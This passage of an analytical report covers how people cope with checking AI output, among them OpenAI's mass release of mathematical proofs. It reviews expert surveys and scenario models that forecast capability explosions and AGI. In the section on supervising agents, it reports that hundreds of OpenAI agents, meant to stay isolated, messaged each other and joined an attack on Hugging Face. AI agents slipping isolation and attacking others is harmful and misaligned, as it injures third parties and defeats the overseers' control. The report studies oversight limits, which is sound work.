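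Experts have since checked the work only piecemeal. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a proof checked in Lean, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. He expects other mathematicians to take time to accept the work. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

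Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks most of the results will turn out to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most worried about the half or more that Lean hasn't checked.

Poor writing makes the backlog worse. A senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, had a better impression of the papers he saw and thought they gave more credit to other people's work.

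Mathematicians could leave the manuscripts unread, which a company can't do with code it is about to run. But someone who has spent three years on one of these problems needs to know whether it is solved, and a proof that might be wrong may be worse for them than no proof at all.

Experts could eventually catch up with this release if nothing similar followed, but so far this year OpenAI has released results in quick succession. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results in August, each with a Lean proof. About two months later, OpenAI published 372 families, with formal proofs for 42% of the main results. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would still have been around 150 families, assuming one main result in each.

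Some people welcomed the release, including Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, who considered it the start of a new era. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. These reactions conflict less than they seem to, because the results may be important and still be more than anyone can absorb.

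### What Lean leaves to people

Lean itself can keep up with a very productive AI. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's system spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more formalising and verifying it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, has described the problem as "apparently" solved. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* says the institute's rules require a deliberately long evaluation.

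To use Lean, somebody has to translate both the theorem and its proof into formal language. Lean then checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, assumptions and rules, but it can't check whether the translated theorem is the one people care about. For example, the translation of a claim about all even numbers could include an extra condition that no number meets. Lean would accept a proof of it, because a claim that applies to no numbers has no counterexamples. A person still has to read the definitions and look for hidden assumptions.

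Reading the formal statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. If the proof takes forty hours to read and the statement takes four, an expert can confirm ten results in the time that one used to take. In the queue model, this would raise the team's capacity from 100 to 1,000.

This gain applies only to correctness, because Lean doesn't check whether a result is new. One of OpenAI's earlier results turned out to be less original than it first appeared. According to Scientific American, its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Recognizing this took mathematicians who knew those papers.

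Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) distinguishes between checking that a proof is valid and understanding the ideas that make it work. Mathematicians need to understand those ideas to apply a method to other problems, and for that they may still have to spend the forty hours. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before the release. The group didn't endorse the results, and it likewise described publication as only a first step towards human understanding.

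Most software has no equivalent of a Lean proof. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. In Anthropic's test, its AI reviewer missed most of the bugs. A company that replaces human reviewers with an AI reviewer therefore takes a bigger risk than a mathematician who trusts Lean.

### Supervising many agents

Agents are harder to check than manuscripts because they can act before anyone reads their messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of its agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July,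 but OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. One person spending thirty seconds on each message or file would need almost fifteen working weeks to read them all. A small sample would probably have been enough to raise the alarm, so a shortage of readers can explain only part of the delay.

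## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Forecasters could help separate the risk of a capability explosion from the risk of AGI by estimating how likely each is to occur without the other and how much harm they would expect in each case, but few have been asked to. Most surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive and then what might follow it, so a respondent who expects an explosion before AGI has no way to record that view.

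### Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire

In 2012 and 2013, the Oxford philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people, and 170 replied. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they avoided the term AGI so that nobody would associate the questions with a particular group. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median estimates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for a 50% chance, and 2075 for a 90% chance.

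Respondents then assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and estimated how likely it was to be followed by a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions." The median estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

Müller and Bostrom took the 10% to mean that experts thought a fast takeoff was unlikely. This figure is the closest their survey comes to a forecast of an explosion, but it measures the time between two levels of ability. If AI was already improving fast enough to go from the level of the typical worker to that of the best in eighteen months, superintelligence would arrive within two years without any acceleration. An explosion that started earlier, while machines were still worse than the typical worker at most jobs, wouldn't show up in the answers.

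The figures also depend heavily on who replied. People who had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median estimate for superintelligence within thirty years was 90%. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI researchers, it was 50%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 others who hadn't replied to find out whether sceptics were missing, but only three answered.

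On the last main question, respondents gave an average 31% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Müller and Bostrom discuss this answer under the heading of superintelligence, although the question mentions only HLMI. Fear of machines taking most jobs and fear of a sudden leap to superintelligence would both have added to the 31%, and the responses don't show which fear a respondent had.

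### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the rounds are very similar, except that a few questions were added and the number of publication venues grew from two to six in 2023.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to consider whether this was feasible and ignore whether it would be adopted. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

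*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, covers the latest survey round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The 50% date was 2042 in that round, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey.

AI Impacts asked other respondents when "all occupations are fully automatable", which sounds nearly the same as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the latest round, they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2098, 56 years after the equivalent date for HLMI. The gap was 69 years in 2023. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, although the definitions and how the questions were asked may explain part of it.

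Comparing forecast dates for a capability explosion and for AGI is risky when they come from different questions, because wording can shift the dates by decades. If a survey put a capability explosion at 2060, the explosion would come 18 years after human-level AI on one wording (2042) and 38 years before it on the other (2098).

The results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points, then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

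### What AI Impacts asked about speed

AI Impacts also asked about a capability explosion. In its 2023 survey, each participant in this part received one of three questions, so a different group answered each one.

| Subject of the question | Answers | What respondents had to assume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 299 | Nothing, but the argument starts with AI doing nearly all research | 29% likely or quite likely, 24% about even, 47% unlikely or quite unlikely |
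| Whether technology will improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten | 298 | HLMI exists | Median 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
| Whether machines will be vastly better than people at all professions | 282 | HLMI exists | Median 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |

The explosion argument is the most relevant here because human-level AI does not appear in it. The argument is that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

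In 2023, 53% of respondents thought the intelligence explosion argument had about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports shares of 54% in 2022 and 51% in 2016. Opinions about the argument hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years earlier. Researchers can evidently revise their forecasts of when AI will reach human level without changing their views on what will happen once AI does AI research.

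However, a respondent could accept the argument without predicting an explosion, for example because they believe that AI will never do nearly all research. The condition is also demanding because it covers research in every field. A system that automated only AI research would not meet it, though Karnofsky's PASTA would. The tenfold speedup is in technology as a whole, so it is closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade than to Chan and colleagues' definition.

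The other two questions assume HLMI, so the answers only cover beliefs about an explosion that comes after AGI. They suggest that some people expect rapid technological change without superintelligence. Respondents gave an 80% chance of much faster progress within thirty years, and a separate group gave a 60% chance of machines that far surpass people. The difference may partly reflect the wording, since the second group was asked about machines that are vastly better than people at *all* professions.

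These answers don't measure how dangerous an explosion would be. AI Impacts asked separately about the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, a question that covers both slow and fast progress. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the average in 2024 was about 18%.

The latest round is also older than its publication date suggests, because researchers answered it in December 2024, before most of the company measurements in earlier sections existed. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which it draws names. These staff are the most likely to have seen AI speed up AI research.

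### A poll on AGI and self-improvement

In a smaller online poll of 103 researchers, held between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews treated AGI and recursive self-improvement as separate questions, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. It defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention.

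| | Exists already | Within two years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 22.3% | 24.3% | 3.9% |
| Recursive self-improvement | 26.2% | 21.4% | 2.9% |

These percentages correspond to 23 respondents who think AGI exists and 27 who think recursive self-improvement is already happening. At least four respondents therefore believe that self-improvement is happening without AGI. The number could be much higher, because the two groups may overlap only partly.

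Four people out of 103 are too few to represent the field, but their answers show that some researchers hold a combination of views that the other surveys could not record. In the same poll, about 30% of respondents thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible.

The definition still describes a loop but sets no minimum speed. A system that helped build a slightly better successor every two years would qualify, although progress that slow would not be an explosion. The poll therefore separates AGI from the mechanism of an explosion more clearly than from the explosion itself.

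### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have made unusually accurate predictions about world events. Panel members explain their forecasts in writing, which makes it easier to see what they had in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the two expert figures gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so an unconditional 50% date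 would be later than 2050.

The panel has also made forecasts about AI research. The institute commented in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities. Kirgis and colleagues found that a system can do well on scored tasks and still fail at open-ended research, so experts who were wrong about benchmarks might be less wrong about the automation of research.

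The answers on risk are more useful. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel considered two possible worlds in 2030, one with slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and one with rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe was defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

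| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |

The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent and then took the median. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, which implies a total of about 7% and again leaves about 5% for other causes. Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but these figures suggest that experts expect rapid AI progress to add to the other dangers without making them much smaller.

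The difference between 30% and 67% may not be an effect of speed, because AI also ends up far more capable in the rapid scenario. There it surpasses the institute's own definition of AGI by 2030, while in the slow scenario it is still an assistant. Forecasters who feared AGI and thought speed was irrelevant could have given the same answers as forecasters who feared only the speed.

To separate the two, the institute would have to hold the level of ability fixed. It could describe two worlds in which AI matches the best humans in 2040. In one, AI gets there through fourteen years of steady improvement. In the other, little changes until 2039, and most of the progress comes within that year. Any difference in the forecasts would be due to the pace or to things respondents associate with it, such as secrecy and competition between companies.

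The written explanations support the idea that speed matters by itself. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how bad things would get. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. That expectation is reasonable if years pass between the warning and the catastrophe, but it is less reassuring in an explosion, when the gap might be a few weeks.

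### Metaculus's definitions and dates

Anyone can make and revise predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Two well-known questions on the site each define AGI by a list of tests that a single system must pass.

To count as "weakly general AI", a system must pass a text-based Turing test and score 90% on questions about ambiguous pronouns. It must also match a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. In July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,800 people was that such a system would arrive in August 2028.

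About 1,900 forecasters estimate that the "first general AI system" will arrive in October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, and score highly on a broad knowledge test and on programming problems like those companies use in job interviews. It must also be able to assemble a detailed model car from the instructions when given a suitable robot body.

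AI researchers don't need to assemble model cars, so an AI system could take over all their work and still fail Metaculus's model car test. If that system set off a capability explosion in 2030, AGI by Metaculus's definition would arrive during or after the explosion, although many people would by then have been calling the system AGI for years.

The two dates are 50 months apart, but this gap is not a forecast of the time between the milestones. If half of the forecasters expected both milestones in 2028 and the other half expected both in 2040, every forecaster would expect a short gap. Small differences in how many people answered each question could still put the combined dates twelve years apart.

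Metaculus also has questions about the time between AI milestones, including how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. These come closer to measuring the speed of progress than questions about arrival dates do. A forecaster who expects a gap of six months probably also expects a capability explosion.

Still, the length of the interval depends on when the tests are run. If nobody ran the *Montezuma's Revenge* test until 2030, the recorded interval would shrink by however long the test had been overdue, even if AI hadn't improved any faster. The interval would also miss an explosion that mostly happened before a system passed all the tests.

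### One forecaster's sum

In October 2024, Samotsvety, a group known for its results in forecasting competitions, estimated how likely various disasters were to kill more than a million people in a single year during the next ten years. For AI, the six forecasters who answered gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. The ordinary average would have been 17%.

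One of the forecasters explained the estimate in three steps:

- The chance of superintelligence within ten years is about 0.4.
- With superintelligence, the chance that AI causes a million deaths in a year is about 0.7, counting misuse, takeovers and wars fought with AI.
- Without superintelligence, the chance is 0.2, for example through misuse or an AI-powered war.

The total is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

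Futures without superintelligence account for 0.12 of the 0.40, or 30% of the risk. This is one of the few forecasts that shows how much danger someone expects from AI that never reaches a given level. A plan that took effect only once superintelligence existed would not cover that 30%.

An explosion and superintelligence can each happen without the other, so that 30% isn't the risk from an explosion, nor is the other 70% the risk from superintelligence alone. The forecaster said the risk without superintelligence is higher if AI gets fairly close to it, but gave no figure for how quickly AI gets there.

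The next table divides the same forecast into four kinds of future. Its numbers are invented, but chosen to match the forecaster's totals.

| Future | Chance | Risk of a million deaths if speed makes no difference | Risk if speed matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence after an explosion | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Superintelligence without an explosion | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| An explosion that stops short of superintelligence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
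| Neither | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| **Total risk** | | **0.40** | **0.40** |

In the third column, an explosion adds no danger once we know whether superintelligence arrives. In the fourth, it makes a million deaths almost twice as likely with superintelligence and three times as likely without it. Both columns are consistent with everything the forecaster wrote down. To choose between them, we would need the forecaster's probability of an explosion with and without superintelligence, and the risk of a million deaths given an explosion in each case.

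### MIT's ranking of 24 risks

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 ranking of 24 AI risks, lists neither AGI nor a capability explosion. The risks it does list include unfair discrimination, fraud, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems. The ranking is based on the judgements of 272 experts, who used the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

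They judged that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or less tangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms. This threshold is much lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

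AGI isn't on the list because the list covers ways AI can do harm, and a level of ability isn't harmful until somebody or something uses it. The nearest entry is "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which the experts considered one of the five most severe risks. It covers skills such as deception, weapons development and self-proliferation, and a system could have several of these while still being far from AGI.

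A capability explosion has no entry for much the same reason. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, mentions self-improvement only as one of several advanced abilities that could lead to mass harm. "Competitive dynamics", another of the five most severe risks, covers companies or countries that release unsafe systems because they are in a race. Such a race could help cause an explosion, but it could also lead to careless releases at today's rate of progress.

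The omission doesn't mean that the experts thought an explosion was unlikely or harmless. They gave numbers for risks on a list organised by type of harm, and an explosion could make many of those risks worse at once without having its own entry. For example, it might give an attacker better weapons and a company more power before regulators could respond.

The sample may also have had little first-hand knowledge of AI research inside companies. Of those who gave their type of employer, 102 were at universities and only nine were at frontier AI companies, according to the full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

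### Double counting

MIT's researchers warned against adding up their percentages, because the categories overlap. If the 18 largest risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they all described the same event, it would be 10%. We can't work out from the ranking where the actual chance falls between these figures.

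Samotsvety deliberately counted events more than once. If an AI system designed a biological weapon and somebody used it in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. This makes sense for people who want to know how often each cause is involved. The group's estimates add up to about 98%, but nobody in the group thought a disaster on this scale was that likely. If we leave out world war, which is already part of war, and treat the other causes as independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 61%. Since one disaster can set off another, the real figure would probably be lower.

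Overlap also affects the Forecasting Research Institute's 67% figure. Some experts attributed more of the risk to AI because they thought it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they found it hard to imagine a disaster without it. Others regarded the main non-AI routes as substantial dangers of their own. Two people could therefore expect the same nuclear war, started by a faulty warning system, and disagree about whether to call it an AI catastrophe.

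A government would face the same problem if it put both AGI and a capability explosion on its list of national risks. Suppose it gave each a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If explosions only happened because of AGI, most of the second 10% might already be included in the first. But if the government removed the explosion from the list, it would leave out any cases in which AI progress sped up without producing AGI.

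The government can avoid both errors by dividing the future into cases that can't overlap, as in the table based on Samotsvety's forecast. Every possible future belongs in exactly one row, so the government can add up the risks without counting any twice. It can also keep two entries on its list for planning, as long as it doesn't add their numbers. A town can similarly plan for both earthquakes and tsunamis without assuming that they would kill different people.

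### How good have the forecasts been?

Nobody has a track record of predicting capability explosions, because none has occurred. The best available evidence comes from forecasts of AI ability, which have a mixed record. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. At a 2006 conference that included many prominent AI researchers, 100 of 123 people said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

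More recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In each round of the AI Impacts survey, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was earlier than in the round before, and over eight years it moved 19 years closer. If researchers had been equally likely to err in either direction, some rounds would probably have moved the date later. The newest date could still be too early, since people may overreact to a few exciting years.

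Superforecasters have also underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably cost around $60 million. The AI experts in the tournament came closer, with a median of $65 million.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* illustrates how far experts can disagree. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81%, and another quarter at 30%. About a year later, the Clay Mathematics Institute described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" solved. If the solution holds up, it will have come about 14 years before the deadline, and the 30% estimates will look much too pessimistic.

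This evidence is a little biased against cautious forecasters. If someone predicts slow progress and progress is fast, we find out within a few years, but we can't tell that a prediction of superintelligence by 2060 is wrong until 2060. The mistakes we can see today are therefore more likely to come from people who underestimated progress.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, people at AI companies have been among the most accurate about recent progress but are too optimistic. They know more about the next generation of systems than outsiders do. They also have money and reputations at stake, and people who already believed in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies.

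Forecasters can predict AI capabilities accurately and still misjudge whether progress will speed up. Someone could predict every benchmark score for the next three years by extending a straight line, but that wouldn't show whether they could predict a later change in the trend. Panels would need short-term questions about the rate of progress to test judgement about an explosion. They could ask how many months it will take for the cost of training a model of a given ability to halve, and whether the next halving will be quicker. Scenario models such as *AI 2027* at least give separate dates for successive capability milestones.

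### No forecast of overload

None of these surveys includes a direct forecast of overload. They cover what machines will be able to do and how much damage they might cause, but rarely how much work people will still be able to check.

The entry in MIT's ranking that comes closest to overload is "governance failure", which covers rules and oversight that "fail to keep pace with AI development". Rules can fall behind because a government is overwhelmed, because companies lobby against them, or because politicians don't want any. Only the first is overload, but the experts gave one set of figures for all three. The entry also leaves out what happens inside companies, where much of the checking has to take place.

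In 2023, AI Impacts asked a related question about whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of the 912 people who answered, 40% thought this unlikely or very unlikely and 20% thought it likely or very likely. The published shares add up to only 80%. A system is harder to supervise when its reasons are hidden, but supervisors can also be overloaded by having too many reasons to read, even if each one is clear.

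The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts on how quickly governments will react. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models. It shows that a government can act quickly against a particular product, but it does not show that officials could do so every week for dozens of systems.

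Forecasts of overload would be fairly easy to set up, because some of the data already exist. For example, He et al. measured the share of one company's code changes that no person had reviewed. A panel could predict that share for 2028 and the number of serious faults that people later find in the unreviewed code. It could also predict how many of OpenAI's 372 families of mathematical results independent experts will have reviewed by the end of 2027. If forecasters made these predictions separately for fast and slow AI progress, with and without AGI, their answers would show whether they expect fast progress or AGI to overwhelm people.

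## Scenario models that date each step separately

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes a separate forecast date for each milestone from automated coding to superintelligence. Readers can tell from the gaps between the dates whether a forecaster expects an explosion, which they couldn't tell from a single date for AGI.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues began with a story, *AI 2027* (2025), in which AI agents take over coding and then AI research in 2027, setting off an intelligence explosion. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. The title refers to the year they considered most likely, but they put more than half of the probability on later years, so their median dates were somewhat later.

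### Five milestones

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the steps more exactly.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do all of the company's AI research, with research taste as good as the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Beat the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
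| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Beat the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The group measures these gaps in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is nine above it. No human has ever been that far above the median, so the group imagines drawing researchers from many parallel Earths.

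The definitions also limit an automated coder to 5% of the company's computing power, and the part of a superhuman researcher that chooses experiments to 1%. Without these limits, a system could qualify even if it needed too much computing power to replace anyone.

AGI isn't on the list because the group considers the term too vague for its model. Henry Papadatos of the French organisation SaferAI has a similar complaint. He told The Guardian that the term made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. But the AI Futures Project still labels TED-AI as "AGI" in some of its charts. This definition is demanding, since a system as good as the median professional would fall far short of it.

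### How the dates have moved

The group published new forecasts three times in 2026, first in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the August forecasts, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) changed them sharply in November. The table shows the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

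| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Assumes progress as fast as technically feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Yes |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Yes |
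| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Yes, in that it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |

A superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder, so the November forecast implies automated coding by 2027. Lifland's date of January 2030 was therefore out of date within three months. His 80% range had been wide, from June 2027 to October 2070.

The authors also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the December 2025 model put superintelligence in 2034, a date the later forecasts have superseded.

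The last column matters because these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The authors adopted that assumption in August; before then, they hadn't agreed on whether to allow for government intervention. If governments paused AI development in early 2027 and no superhuman researcher appeared that year, that wouldn't make the forecast wrong.

### Estimating the first step

In the simplest version of the August model, the date of the automated coder depends on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The authors subtract 1, so that no speedup counts as zero, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19:

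log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it allows for automation speeding up further progress.

The starting value is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, and an uplift of 1.2 would push the date back to spring 2029. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join an experiment that might make them work without it.

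Two other methods, based on METR's time horizons and on the revenue of AI companies, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### Estimating the later steps

The original AI 2027 model estimated how long the research between one milestone and the next would take people without AI, then adjusted that time for how much AI would speed them up. If people would need ten years and the speedup rose from 5 times to 20 times along the way, the step would take about a year.

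The group later found several mistakes in this model. It hadn't properly allowed for software progress getting harder, it ignored the computing power needed for experiments, and it had a bug in how it estimated the speedup from AI that couldn't yet do all the coding. With Lifland's median parameters, the revised model moved the "superhuman coder", a more demanding version of the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller effect of early automation, and about one came from including experiments. The rest came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and from new estimates of other parameters. Most of the delay came from corrections to the model, though reports of a delayed "doom timeline" could easily give the impression that AI itself had slowed down that much.

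In the current model, the time from automated coder to superhuman researcher depends mostly on the AI's research taste, because coding is no longer the bottleneck. The group estimates how good that taste will be when coding is automated and how fast it will improve. For the second estimate, it looks at how quickly AI has gone from matching weaker people to matching the best people on other tasks.

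After that, the key number is *b*, the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous one took. If *b* is below 1, progress accelerates, much as it does when r is above 1 in the equation used by Chan and colleagues. The AI 2027 model had a *b* of about 0.7. In the December 2025 model, Lifland's median was 1.2, counting only improvements in taste. If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take about eight months with a *b* of 0.7 and 22 months with a *b* of 1.2. Extra computing power would shorten both times.

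The estimate is very uncertain. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, and 17% were at least as fast as AI 2027. The August model also includes the time needed to train a new system before its improvements can help, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Ord's generation time describes this kind of delay.

The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. In December 2025, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, capped the length of some of his simulated takeoffs for the same reason. He also gave a 25% chance that hidden delays would make any takeoff last at least six months.

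Each simulation produces a date for every milestone, so the group can measure the gap between milestones within the same simulation. This isn't possible with the two Metaculus dates.

### Davidson's earlier model

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do 20% of them and then all of them. It had no named steps between those two points. As AI took over more tasks, research would speed up and the remaining tasks would take less time to automate.

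If full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If automation gradually triples the pace of progress along the way, takeoff shortens to about two years and two months.

Davidson based the total requirement on estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and his own settings gave 2040 for AGI. AI Futures Project says computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and updated versions of his model give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His model includes AI research on chips, which the newer model adds only through the forecasters' adjustments, but it puts less emphasis on research taste. Neither Davidson nor the makers of a similar model at Epoch AI claim that their model accurately describes progress after full automation.

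### The surprise of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

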